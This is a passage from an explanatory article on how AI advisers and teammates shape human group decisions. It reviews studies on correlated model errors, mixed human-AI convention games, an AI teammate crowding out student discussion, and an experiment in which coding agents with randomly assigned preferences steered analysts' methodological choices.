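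A dissenting AI that makes people less willing to switch answers preserves their wrong answers as well as their right ones. If people had treated the unanimous income panel as they treated the divided one, they would have kept 39 percentage points more of their right answers but accepted 44 points fewer corrections. This would have made them more accurate overall only if the panel was wrong in more than 53% of its disagreements with them. On reoffending and dating, where the loss of corrections is smaller, the threshold is about 40%.

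*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested a related arrangement and controlled how often the advisers disagreed. In two experiments with 428 and 516 people, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI, and some also saw a second opinion on every review. Second opinions reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice, especially when the second opinions often contradicted the AI. Accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether the second opinions were labelled as coming from another person or another AI.

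Lu and colleagues found a likely reason in an exploratory analysis, which was that the second opinions often disagreed with the AI when it was right. To improve accuracy, a dissenter has to object more often when the majority is wrong than when it is right, or give reasons that help people judge which is the case. An agent that always argues the other side can therefore improve accuracy only if its arguments help people make that judgment.

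In a third experiment with 336 participants, some could request a second opinion instead of always seeing one. Those who requested at least one relied less on bad advice without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of the benefit may reflect differences between those who asked and those who didn't. Optional second opinions are still promising for the maintainer in the earlier example, who could request another review when she doubts a change instead of getting one on every pull request.

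### When more agreement is weaker evidence

A unanimous panel should be more persuasive if its members could have disagreed. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7% (0.3³). When they agree, they are therefore right 92.7% of the time (34.3 ÷ (34.3 + 2.7)). With five advisers, the figure is 98.6%.

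Now suppose that half the time, without the reader knowing it, all the advisers copy one source that is itself right 70% of the time. In general, if *n* advisers agree, each is right with probability *q*, and they all copy one source with probability *c*, then:

P(right, given that all agree) = [*cq* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)(*q*ⁿ + (1 − *q*)ⁿ)]

With *q* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, this comes to 0.5215 ÷ 0.685 for three advisers, or 76.1%. For five advisers it is 74.2%, so the larger unanimous panel is weaker evidence. Less frequent copying has a similar effect:

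| Advisers, all agreeing | Never copy | Copy 10% of the time | Copy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.7% | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| 9 | 99.95% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Agreement among more advisers can be weaker evidence that they are right, because it makes it more likely that they copied a single source. Advisers who copy always agree, whereas five independent ones are unanimous only 17% of the time. If copying happens half the time, the chance that a unanimous panel has copied is 73% for three advisers and 85% for five. As the panel grows, unanimity almost certainly means copying, and the chance that the unanimous answer is right falls toward 70%, the accuracy of the single source.

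In this model, a four-to-one majority is better evidence than a unanimous five. Advisers who all copy one source cannot split, so a split means that they answered independently. Four independent advisers against one are right 92.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a unanimous five. Most people would assume that unanimity is better evidence, as did Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, who switched less often when one of the five dissented.

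They were not necessarily wrong to do so, because the model leaves out differences in difficulty. If panels are unanimous mostly in easy cases, as may have happened in their study, a unanimous panel deserves more trust than a divided one. The result also depends on either all the agents copying or none of them doing so. If four agents share a source and the fifth does not, a four-to-one split is only one opinion against another. A person who sees only the recommendations cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

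The same effect appears outside AI. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which errs 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred is contaminated in a way that makes the test point to Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. If every test points to Britain, the probability of a British origin peaks at about 95% after five tests, falls to about 62% after 20, and eventually approaches 50%. This limit is lower than the 70% in the copying example because tests on a contaminated pot give no information about its origin, whereas a copied adviser is still right more often than not.

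Gunn and colleagues apply the reasoning to police line-ups, which can lead every witness to pick the same innocent suspect if they are badly run. They also cite an ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty. They argue that complete agreement among 23 judges was more likely to reflect a fault in the proceedings than overwhelming proof.

### How often language models make the same mistake

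AI advisers can share an error without copying each other, because models that never exchange a message can learn the same misconception from similar text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. The vote may still beat a model picked at random, which matters to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. But agreement among a large majority would often have reflected a shared misconception.

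Models also make similar errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that require rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme quantities. Averaging the models' answers left their bias almost unchanged, whereas it would have cut the bias to about a quarter if their errors had been independent.

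Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In that study, models from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more similar errors among models with shared characteristics, so variety may help somewhat. But it also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, and that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel could therefore make its members less independent.

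Agreement between AI answers is still some evidence that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and measured how often repeated answers from the same model agreed. The majority answer was more likely to be correct when more of the answers agreed, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was over-confident without being more accurate.

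A second panel of AIs is a poor check on whether the first panel's agreement means it is right, because both may make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human raters' final labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. The raters agreed with one another at only about 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so some of the gap may come from uncertain human labels.

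## Groups whose share of AI members grows

Most people in the experiments above faced the agents alone. In a real team, several people may work with several agents, and the agents' share of the team can grow. In 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University tested how that share affects the language a group settles on.

Each group had 24 members, and language-model agents made up 0, 12.5, 33.3, 50 or 75% of them. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired the members at random. Both partners looked at the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and each wrote one sentence describing it. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People could earn up to 2 yuan a round for a close match and lose up to 1 yuan for a poor one. They knew that a partner might be an agent, but not how many agents there were. The figure never changed, so a group could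 gradually settle on a standard description of it.

### How alike the descriptions became

To measure agreement, the researchers used a program that converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. Consensus strength in round *t* is:

C(t) = average over all members of [yᵢ(t) − ȳᵢ + ȳ]

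Here yᵢ(t) is member *i*'s average similarity to the other 23 in that round, ȳᵢ is the same member's average over all 40 rounds, and ȳ is the average over all members and rounds. The last two terms are meant to remove personal habits of style, such as wordiness, but they cancel because the average of ȳᵢ over all members is ȳ. Consensus strength is therefore the average similarity of all pairs, so a style that the agents share counts as agreement.

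| Agents' share | People / agents | Final consensus strength | Compared with all-human group | Pairs made up of a person and an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 / 0 | 0.695 | – | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 / 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 / 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 46% |
| 50% | 12 / 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 52% |
| 75% | 6 / 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 39% |

The researchers describe three patterns, depending on the share of agents in the group. A few agents helped the group converge on descriptions that came mostly from people. At middling shares, agents disrupted agreement. When agents made up 75% of the group, agreement was strong again, but on the agents' descriptions.

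Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. Suppose final similarity averages 0.7 between two people, 0.9 between two agents and 0.5 between a person and an agent. Even if people and agents had no influence on each other, consensus strength would be 0.66 at the lowest share, 0.63 at one-third, 0.64 at one-half and 0.73 at 75%. It dips in the middle because mixed pairs are most common there, and it recovers because at 75% more than half of all pairs are two agents. These similarities are invented and do not reproduce the rise at 12.5%, but the example shows that the dip and the recovery alone are poor evidence that anyone's language changed.

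Two sentences can also score high while expressing different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, because the answers shared a topic and a format. The study used other prompts and a different program for the vectors, so its numbers are not directly comparable. But 24 descriptions of one tangram also share a topic and a format, and some of the 0.695 in the all-human group must come from that.

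### Who supplied the agreement

The researchers therefore also traced where the final descriptions came from. They counted a word as part of the group's final vocabulary if it appeared in each of the last five rounds, and identified concepts by grouping descriptions with similar content. Agents supplied 60.7% of the final words when they made up a third of the group, and all the concepts when they made up 75%.

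When agents made up one-third of the group, they influenced wording more than ideas. After adjusting for the number of agents, the researchers found that the agents' score for contributing concepts was about 60% of their score for contributing words. A weakness of both measures is that a word stays in the vocabulary if just one member uses it each round, so a single agent can keep its word there by repeating it.

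The content of the descriptions differed too. Groups led by people described the figure more concretely, treated it as a whole and more often showed it doing something, while groups led by agents tended to list its parts. Three language models rated the descriptions and agreed on the direction of these differences. To give invented examples, a group led by people might settle on "a person leaning back with one leg raised", and a group led by agents on "an abstract figure composed of triangles and a square".

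*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast with a different model, GPT-5. One partner described a tangram and the other had to pick it out of a grid. Analogies, such as "the ice skater", made up 68% of the descriptions when two people played and 5% when two copies of GPT-5 played. The rest of GPT-5's descriptions were wholly or partly geometric.

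### Why the agents pulled the group toward them

According to the Tsinghua researchers, the agents' influence began with the similarity of their first sentences, since copies of one model interpret a figure in much the same way. The agents then changed their descriptions little from one round to the next, so a person who wanted to match her next partner kept encountering nearly the same sentence and had a reason to move toward it. Each person who moved brought the group's average closer to the agents, which gave the remaining people more reason to follow.

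People meet agents more often as the agents' share grows. Over 40 rounds, a person would meet an agent about five times at the lowest share, 14 times at one-third and 31 times at 75%. At the middle shares, people met agents too rarely to adopt their descriptions, and the agents kept consistently to their own, so the group was left with competing ways to describe the figure.

To choose the tangram, the researchers had the agents' model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, write ten independent descriptions of each candidate and kept figures whose descriptions had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. Before the agents interacted, their descriptions were therefore about as similar as the all-human group's were after 40 rounds of practice.

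Other experiments partly support this account. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents that had played a describing game together with artificial pairs whose members had not played together. The labels overlapped almost completely in both kinds of pair, so playing together had added little. But in Jones and colleagues' experiment, two copies of GPT-5 picked the right figure only 56% of the time at first and 99% by the fourth of five blocks. This suggests that even identical models had to work out some of their shared descriptions.

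It is less clear whether agents built on different models would exert the same pull. Jiang and colleagues report in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models from different families often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence and concluded that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remained after they accounted for that. Agreement that comes from a shared starting point is weak evidence that a description is good, but in this game a description was worth copying as long as it was common.

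### Changing the agents' behaviour

The researchers then kept the agents' share at one-third and changed how the agents behaved. They told the agents in one group to keep their own wording rather than adopt a partner's, and those in another to imitate their partners. They report that upsetting the balance between keeping one's wording and adopting a partner's weakened the pull toward agent-led agreement. This suggests that, to influence people, agents must keep to their own wording but also stay close enough to people's descriptions for people to move toward them.

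A third group had agents built on a smaller model of the same family. Consensus strength rose from 0.534 to 0.725, and the agents contributed less to the concepts relative to the words. The researchers think the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people had no fixed target and converged among themselves. This is plausible, but the two models may also have differed in how they first described the figure, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

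The group with 18 stronger agents also scored 0.725. In one of these two groups, people were the majority and the agents were inconsistent, while in the other, agents supplied every concept. The level of agreement alone does not distinguish the two groups.

The direct measurements of adoption are harder to interpret. The researchers defined adoption as how far a member's description moved, from one round to the next, toward the partner's sentence in the later round. But partners could not see each other's sentences until both had finished writing. Taken literally, the formula measures drift toward what is common in the group rather than a response to a particular partner. The way the formula numbers the rounds may be a mistake.

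### Resistance to partners who seemed to be AI

After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds. For each, they said whether they thought the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower when they thought the partner was an AI, and 0.23 points higher for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average.

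At the low and middle shares, people were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. At 75% the gap reversed, and they were 0.88 points more willing. The researchers conclude that resistance to AI gives way to conformity pressure as agents become more numerous, but the 75% group had only six people. If they are right, closeness to the group's average should distinguish the supposed AI partners more as the agents' share grows. It did, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.170). The analysis also treats 495 ratings from only 55 people as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

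"Conformity pressure" may also be the wrong name for what these ratings show. Members earned money by matching a partner they could not choose, and the description closest to the group's average gave them the best chance of a match. Preferring it was a good strategy even for a member who felt no pressure and thought it was poor.

People agreed less with their group's final description when 75% of its members were AI than when the AI share was lowest (p = 0.004). Across all possible pairs of one person from each condition, the person from the low-share group agreed more in about 87% of cases. People at 75% also tended to see the outcome as more AI-led, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060). They had gone along with a description without being persuaded by it, much as Song's participants reported pressure from five agents without a matching change of opinion.

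### One group for each share

Each condition had exactly enough people for one group. The experiment had eight groups and 127 people in total, and the finding about three regimes comes from five of those groups. The statistical tests treat members or pairs within a group as separate observations, which is how comparing the two models could produce a z-score of 14 from two groups. But members who have spent 40 rounds copying one another are not independent. If one early description happened to catch on in a group, it would affect every score in that group.

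Games of this kind can end differently each time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran many groups of 24 identical agents that earned points by choosing the same name as their partner. Every group reached agreement, but not always on the same name. When they added agents that always used a rival name, the number needed to overturn the convention depended on which name the group had settled on. Experiments with people have put the share needed at about 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10 and 40%. The Tsinghua results therefore give little reason to expect trouble at a one-third share in particular.

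A second experiment with mixed groups points the other way. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, arranged participants in a five-by-five grid, where they chose and rewrote their neighbours' statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. The half-AI network ended with the least polarisation, 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the all-human network and an average of 0.36 for the all-AI ones. But the half-AI and all-human networks ran only once each. The all-AI network ran 21 times, and the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If networks that include people vary as much, the 0.25 gap between the half-AI and all-human runs could easily be chance. Chance could also explain the dip at the middle shares in the tangram game.

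### When going along is costly

People do not always follow a majority of agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 chose each round between two identical roads, which slowed with each extra driver. A message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might switch to it. Nearly all the agents responded by avoiding that road, which left it almost empty.

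The people chose the named road 65% of the time with five agents in the group, 83% with ten and 91% with fifteen. In the groups with fifteen agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. There were eight groups of each kind, so this result is much less likely to depend on one unusual group. The people chose this road without knowing whom they were playing with. On average, they guessed that 63% of the players were AI when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

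In both games, the agents behaved alike, and they outnumbered the people when the share of agents was highest. People moved toward the agents' behavior when matching it paid and away from it when it did not. The simplest explanation is that people learned what earned them money, which does not require a general tendency to defer to an AI majority.

A maintainer deciding on a pull request is in neither position, because she gains nothing by matching the agents' words and is worse off agreeing with them if the code is faulty. The tangram game had no wrong descriptions, so it cannot show whether people would give up a correct judgement. Three agents in a channel with one maintainer and 18 agents in a group of 24 both make up 75%, but that alone doesn't make the two cases comparable.

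The game is more relevant to the language a team uses to discuss its decisions. If the agents on a project always call a certain kind of change a "minor cleanup", their human colleagues may start using the phrase because everyone understands it, even though nobody argued for it and some of them might think it a poor description. A later reviewer could still read "minor cleanup" as somebody's judgement about the risk.

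## Small human teams with one AI teammate

A single AI teammate can affect a small team's decision without arguing for any option. If people take their questions and objections to the AI, they have less reason to raise them with one another, and doubts that would have come up between colleagues may go unspoken. The maintainer in the earlier example might ask the reviewing agent whether a change is safe, and so never hear from a colleague who has seen similar code fail. An experiment that only measures whether people move toward an AI's opinion would not detect that they are talking to each other less.

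*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues, compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), each team had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached, and to justify the decision to the authority that would approve it. Halfway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route.

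The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, playing a student-like peer called "Clever Lamarr" and told to avoid the service language of a chatbot. It was the most talkative member of every team it joined. In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026), the consultant Scott Graffius notes that the researchers capped its messages at 50 tokens (roughly 35 to 40 words). The AI must therefore have dominated the chat mainly by posting often.

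### What happened to the students' talk

Nixon's team used Group Communication Analysis, a method that compares the meaning of chat messages by computer to work out who responds to whom. It has six measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much a member posts, compared with an equal share | Highest for the AI |
| Internal cohesion | How closely a member's messages resemble their own earlier ones | Highest for the AI |
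| Newness | How much a member adds to what the group has already said | Lowest for the AI |
| Communication density | How much meaning a member's messages carry for their length | Lowest for the AI |
| Responsivity | How closely a member's messages relate to what others have just said | Lower between students in the AI teams |
| Social impact | How far others' later messages take up what a member said | Lower between students in the AI teams |

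In questionnaires, students with an AI teammate also reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the team than students in all-human teams. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt.

The experiment was too small to measure any of these differences precisely. If each team counts as one observation, comparing 16 teams with 17 gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it is about one standard deviation or more, which is large. Differences that reach significance in such a small sample also tend to be overestimated.

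Responsivity is also an imperfect measure of attention. A student who answers "the storm gets there by six" with "who pays for the helicopter?" may have listened carefully and moved on, but the two messages have little meaning in common. But two students who both reply to the AI's repeated points should sound more alike, which would raise their measured responsivity. Responsivity fell anyway, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

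The link between the AI's dominance and students feeling undervalued is only a correlation, as Graffius points out, because nobody varied how much the AI talked. Students who already felt ignored may have written less, leaving the AI with a larger share of the chat.

### One student fewer

The AI took a student's place, so the AI teams differed from the all-human teams both in having an AI and in having two people instead of three. Each student on an AI team had one human teammate to talk to instead of two. A student who divided replies evenly between teammates would send half of them to the AI, even if the AI had no effect on how attentive she was to people.

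Nixon's team used per-student measures to reduce this problem. Such measures can adjust for the smaller number of human messages, but a pair also differs socially because it has no third person to break a silence or take a side. A student whose only human partner says little may feel that she does not belong, whatever the AI does.

SmarterArticles reports that the social cost was there from the start. One would expect this if a talkative AI crowds people out, but also if the cost comes from lacking a third student, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

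How much the confound matters depends on the decision a manager faces. If she is thinking of replacing one of three colleagues with an AI, the experiment makes the right comparison, because she would also lose a colleague. If she wants to add an AI to an existing team, the experiment is much less informative. Testing groups of two students without an AI, or three students with one, would have helped to separate the effect of adding the AI from the effect of removing a person.

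Graffius points out other limits of the study. The students worked in newly formed teams with no assigned roles, the chat lasted one session, and only three men were in the AI teams. He gives the number of students as 80, though full teams would have had 83. The study also lacked a strong measure of decision quality, so less talk between the students may not have made their decisions worse.

### Other signs of displacement

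*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, found that a GPT-4 agent steered the group's decisions but remained socially detached. Such an agent may influence people through its proposals as well as by taking up room in the discussion, so its effect on a decision would be hard to attribute to displacement alone.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a study of a very different task, team members had to coordinate the controls of a simulated vehicle. Teams with an AI pilot also spoke less often and more briefly than human-only teams, although the AI spoke more than its human teammates. When the task became harder and coordination probably mattered most, the human-only teams talked slightly more and the mixed teams talked less. In *AI-teaming* (2024), a review of the field, Schmutz, Outland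 and colleagues conclude that adding an AI teammate often reduces communication, coordination and trust.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026), in which several people discussed ethical questions with several agents, helps explain why people would turn to an AI they value less than their colleagues. Participants often directed their criticisms and requests for clarification to the agents. They rated the agents' contributions below those of the other people, but found the agents easier to deal with. They also felt less social pressure and less need to fill silences, which let them concentrate on what they wanted to say. This could help a shy member. But the comfort came partly from directing criticism at an agent, so people had fewer chances to test one another's arguments.

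The clearest randomised evidence that AI use displaces human contact comes from a study of individuals rather than teams. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person, spent more time socialising and reported less loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the results support the idea that ordinary, practical use replaces some human contact. However, they were not making a joint decision, and knowing they had given up AI may have prompted them to seek company.

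A workplace survey supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article on the survey, which covered more than a thousand desk workers. Those who turned to AI instead of a teammate more often reported less trust and poorer coordination. However, people who do not trust their colleagues have a good reason to ask an AI instead, so the cause could run in either direction.

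### A facilitator and a peer in the escape room

How much an AI talks and what kind of contribution it makes are both partly design choices. In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) compared a facilitator agent called Fiona with a peer agent called Ava in digital escape rooms, where a team solves linked puzzles against the clock. Both agents were proactive, meaning they contributed without being asked. Six groups of four people each played once without AI and once with each agent.

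Fiona summarised the discussion and suggested ways to organise the group. Ava proposed ideas, answered questions and helped the group remember what it had found. The clues were spread over two screens, so the people at one screen had to talk to those at the other. The researchers chose puzzles that the best AI models of the time could not solve when given only the puzzle, which made Ava a fallible teammate rather than a source of answers.

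Ava sometimes helped a group solve a puzzle with a timely hint or a reminder of a forgotten detail. But she also increased the team's workload, interrupted its flow and led some members to rely on her too much. Even her good suggestions took time to read and check, which left the team less time for the puzzle.

Fiona did less harm but was also less helpful. Teams paid attention to her summaries at first and got some structure from them, but began to ignore them when they were long, repetitive or badly timed. She had little effect on results. A manager who wants to protect conversation between colleagues might prefer this role, but has little reason to include an agent that people ignore.

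The groups also responded to Ava differently over time. Some relied on her ideas at first and later used them more thoughtfully. Others were enthusiastic early on, then became dependent on her and were disappointed, and some grew frustrated and stopped engaging with her. With only six groups, an average would hide these differences, and one sudden insight could decide whether a group solved a puzzle.

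Mukhopadhyay and colleagues list "siloed communication" among the risks they identified. This is consistent with displacement, but it comes from an interpretation of what people said and did in an exploratory study. The experiment varied the agent's role but did not separately vary how much the people talked to one another.

### When the AI knows what the team does not

Talk between colleagues matters most when each knows something the others don't. Suppose three colleagues must choose between two suppliers. Supplier B has two advantages, and all three colleagues know both. Supplier A has three advantages, but each colleague knows a different one. Each colleague therefore knows of two advantages for B and one for A, and prefers B even though A has more. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because people can tell which option is best only when they pool what they know.

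Teams often fail at such tasks. They negotiate over the preferences they arrived with, spend their time on facts that everybody already has, and give less weight to a fact that only one person knows because nobody else can confirm it.

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave a hidden-profile task to 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams had no AI, some had a ChatGPT-based teammate with all the relevant knowledge, and others had one with only part of it, like the human members.

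Teams with the fully informed AI made more accurate decisions than all-human teams. The researchers attribute this to better handling of information, trust in the AI and a balance between working with it and with one another. They had some basis for this explanation because they analysed surveys, video recordings and chat logs as well as the final choices, but they describe the study as exploratory.

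An AI with partial knowledge reduced the usual failings only moderately, and teams with this AI did not outperform all-human teams. Some of these teams mistrusted the AI or made poor use of its information. The difference between the two arrangements suggests that much of the benefit came from the AI's information. A complete written list of facts might have helped as well, and comparing the AI with such a list would show how much the AI itself added.

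Another possible complication is team size. Given the number of people, if every team had two or three human members, 28 teams had two and 53 had three. This would fit a design in which the AI replaced a person in one of the three arrangements and joined a full team in another. If so, the partly informed AI had to make up for a missing colleague, much as in Nixon's experiment, while the fully informed one did not.

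Despite this uncertainty, Zercher and colleagues provide good evidence that an AI teammate can improve a group decision. Less discussion may be worthwhile if the AI reliably has the facts that the discussion would have brought out. Teams can rarely be sure of this at work, because an AI may have every document and still lack what a colleague learned from a phone call.

### Named agents and the sense of a team

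An AI can also weaken people's attachment to a team without making the team's work worse. In the University of Arizona's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Team?*, researcher Agrim Sachdeva describes an experiment in which teams created a retail advertisement from text, an image and a slide design. The teams ranged from all humans to one person with three named AI agents.

When people and agents were equal in number, participants were more likely to see the team as split into a human side and an AI side. When agents outnumbered people, participants identified less with the team and were less satisfied with both the process and the result. Yet the finished work was equally good. A team whose manager judges it only by output may therefore have little reason to notice the problem.

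One visible agent among a majority of people did not cause the same trouble. This appears to conflict with Nixon's result, since two students and one AI also form a human majority. The tasks may explain the difference. People can divide an advertisement into parts, but they have to talk through a moral dilemma, so an AI that fills the conversation gets in the way of the work. Clever Lamarr was also unusually talkative and added little. In addition, a feeling of belonging is slightly different from identifying with a team.

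Sachdeva recommends keeping visible agents in the minority, avoiding teams of one person and one agent, and putting several specialised agents behind a single interface. A single interface would stop people from feeling outnumbered and keep several copies of one model from looking like independent supporters of a proposal. But it could hide useful disagreement, because a maintainer who sees one combined recommendation would not know that one of three agents had objected.

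Some of these effects may weaken over time. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with an AI teammate for five weeks, and their view of the team's collaboration improved even though they rated the agent's helpfulness low. Teams often work better together as members get to know one another, so the agent may have contributed little to the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that effects seen in the first 18 minutes will last.

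### From less talk to a different decision

Displacement can change a decision only if an AI reduces or redirects talk between people and that change alters what they choose. Nixon's experiment tests the first step, though the missing student seriously complicates the result. Zhao's experiment tests it more cleanly, but in everyday life. None of these studies tests the second step. Zercher's team measured both discussion and decision quality, but they varied the AI's knowledge rather than the amount of human talk, so their results only suggest how the two are connected.

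Less talk doesn't necessarily mean worse work, either. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on real product-development problems. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared human pairs with pairs of one person and one AI. Personal conversation correlated with higher productivity in the human pairs, while direct, task-focused instructions correlated with better performance in the human-AI pairs. These results are correlational, but they suggest that some of the talk an AI displaces is useful only between people. Team members who still have to work with one another would lose that benefit.

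An AI can also change what people say to one another without reducing how much they say. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had people answer customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT that was either empathic or formal, and then interviewed them face to face. In the interviews, participants used more of the AI's language than the task alone would explain. In a second experiment, a voice assistant also affected what teams of three or four paid attention to. A team that discusses only the risks its AI has mentioned may overlook others, however long it talks.

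A direct test of displacement could combine Nixon's design with a hidden profile. Every team would have three people, each with different facts, and an AI that never recommended an option or supplied a fact. The AI would post often in half the teams and rarely in the other half. The researchers would count how many of their own facts the people shared and how often they found the best option. If people shared fewer facts and chose worse when the AI posted often, the AI would have changed their decisions without recommending anything.

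## Analysts who adopted their agent's preferences

An agent that recommends one of several reasonable options can determine a decision that its user believes she made herself. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an experiment on this on 27 October 2026. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts the same data and a coding agent, and flipped coins to decide which options each agent would favour. They were testing what Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption, that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

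The analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended what the cooperative should do with the programme, such as extend it to all farms or end it.

### Four choices without a right answer

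To reach a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) describes some of these options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could compare the farms' productivity levels, adjusting for differences between the farms, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much the enrolled farms improved with how much the others did. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover all the cooperative's members or only the enrolled farms, and how to weight the data.

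Choices like these can reverse a result. A programme that raises harvests by getting farmers to buy expensive fertiliser may look good when measured per hectare but poor when measured per dollar, and neither measure is wrong.

Separate coin flips set the agent's preference on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know the preferences were set this way. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that the agents had to argue for the assigned option without misrepresenting the data, and to change position if the evidence contradicted it.

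The experiment measured whether an analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. Over-reliance doesn't apply here, because it requires wrong advice.

### How much the coin decided

On average, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. The rate was 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to cover, according to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel.

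Without any influence, the figure would be about 50%. This holds even if nearly all analysts prefer the same option, because the coin would match their preference half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main estimate is the difference that the coin made:

Effect of the lean = P(chooses A, if the agent favours A) − P(chooses A, if the agent favours B)

The effect of the agent's preference equals twice the average rate of following minus one, or 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. If no analyst picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and the coin flip matched that option in 14 by chance. The 86% rate somewhat overstates how often the agent made a difference, but an effect of 72 points is very large, and chance is not a plausible explanation (p < 0.001).

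Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% indicates how often they would have changed their minds anyway. The coin therefore made a difference of about 54 percentage points among these analysts, compared with 72 overall.

Having a view beforehand seems to have offered some protection, though the experiment did not assign people to have one. If the agent agreed with about half of the stated preferences, as expected from coin flips, analysts who stated a preference ended up with the agent's option about 77% of the time (the average of 94% and 60%). The overall rate was 86%, so analysts who stated no preference must have ended up with the agent's option more than 86% of the time.

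### Persuaded or deferring

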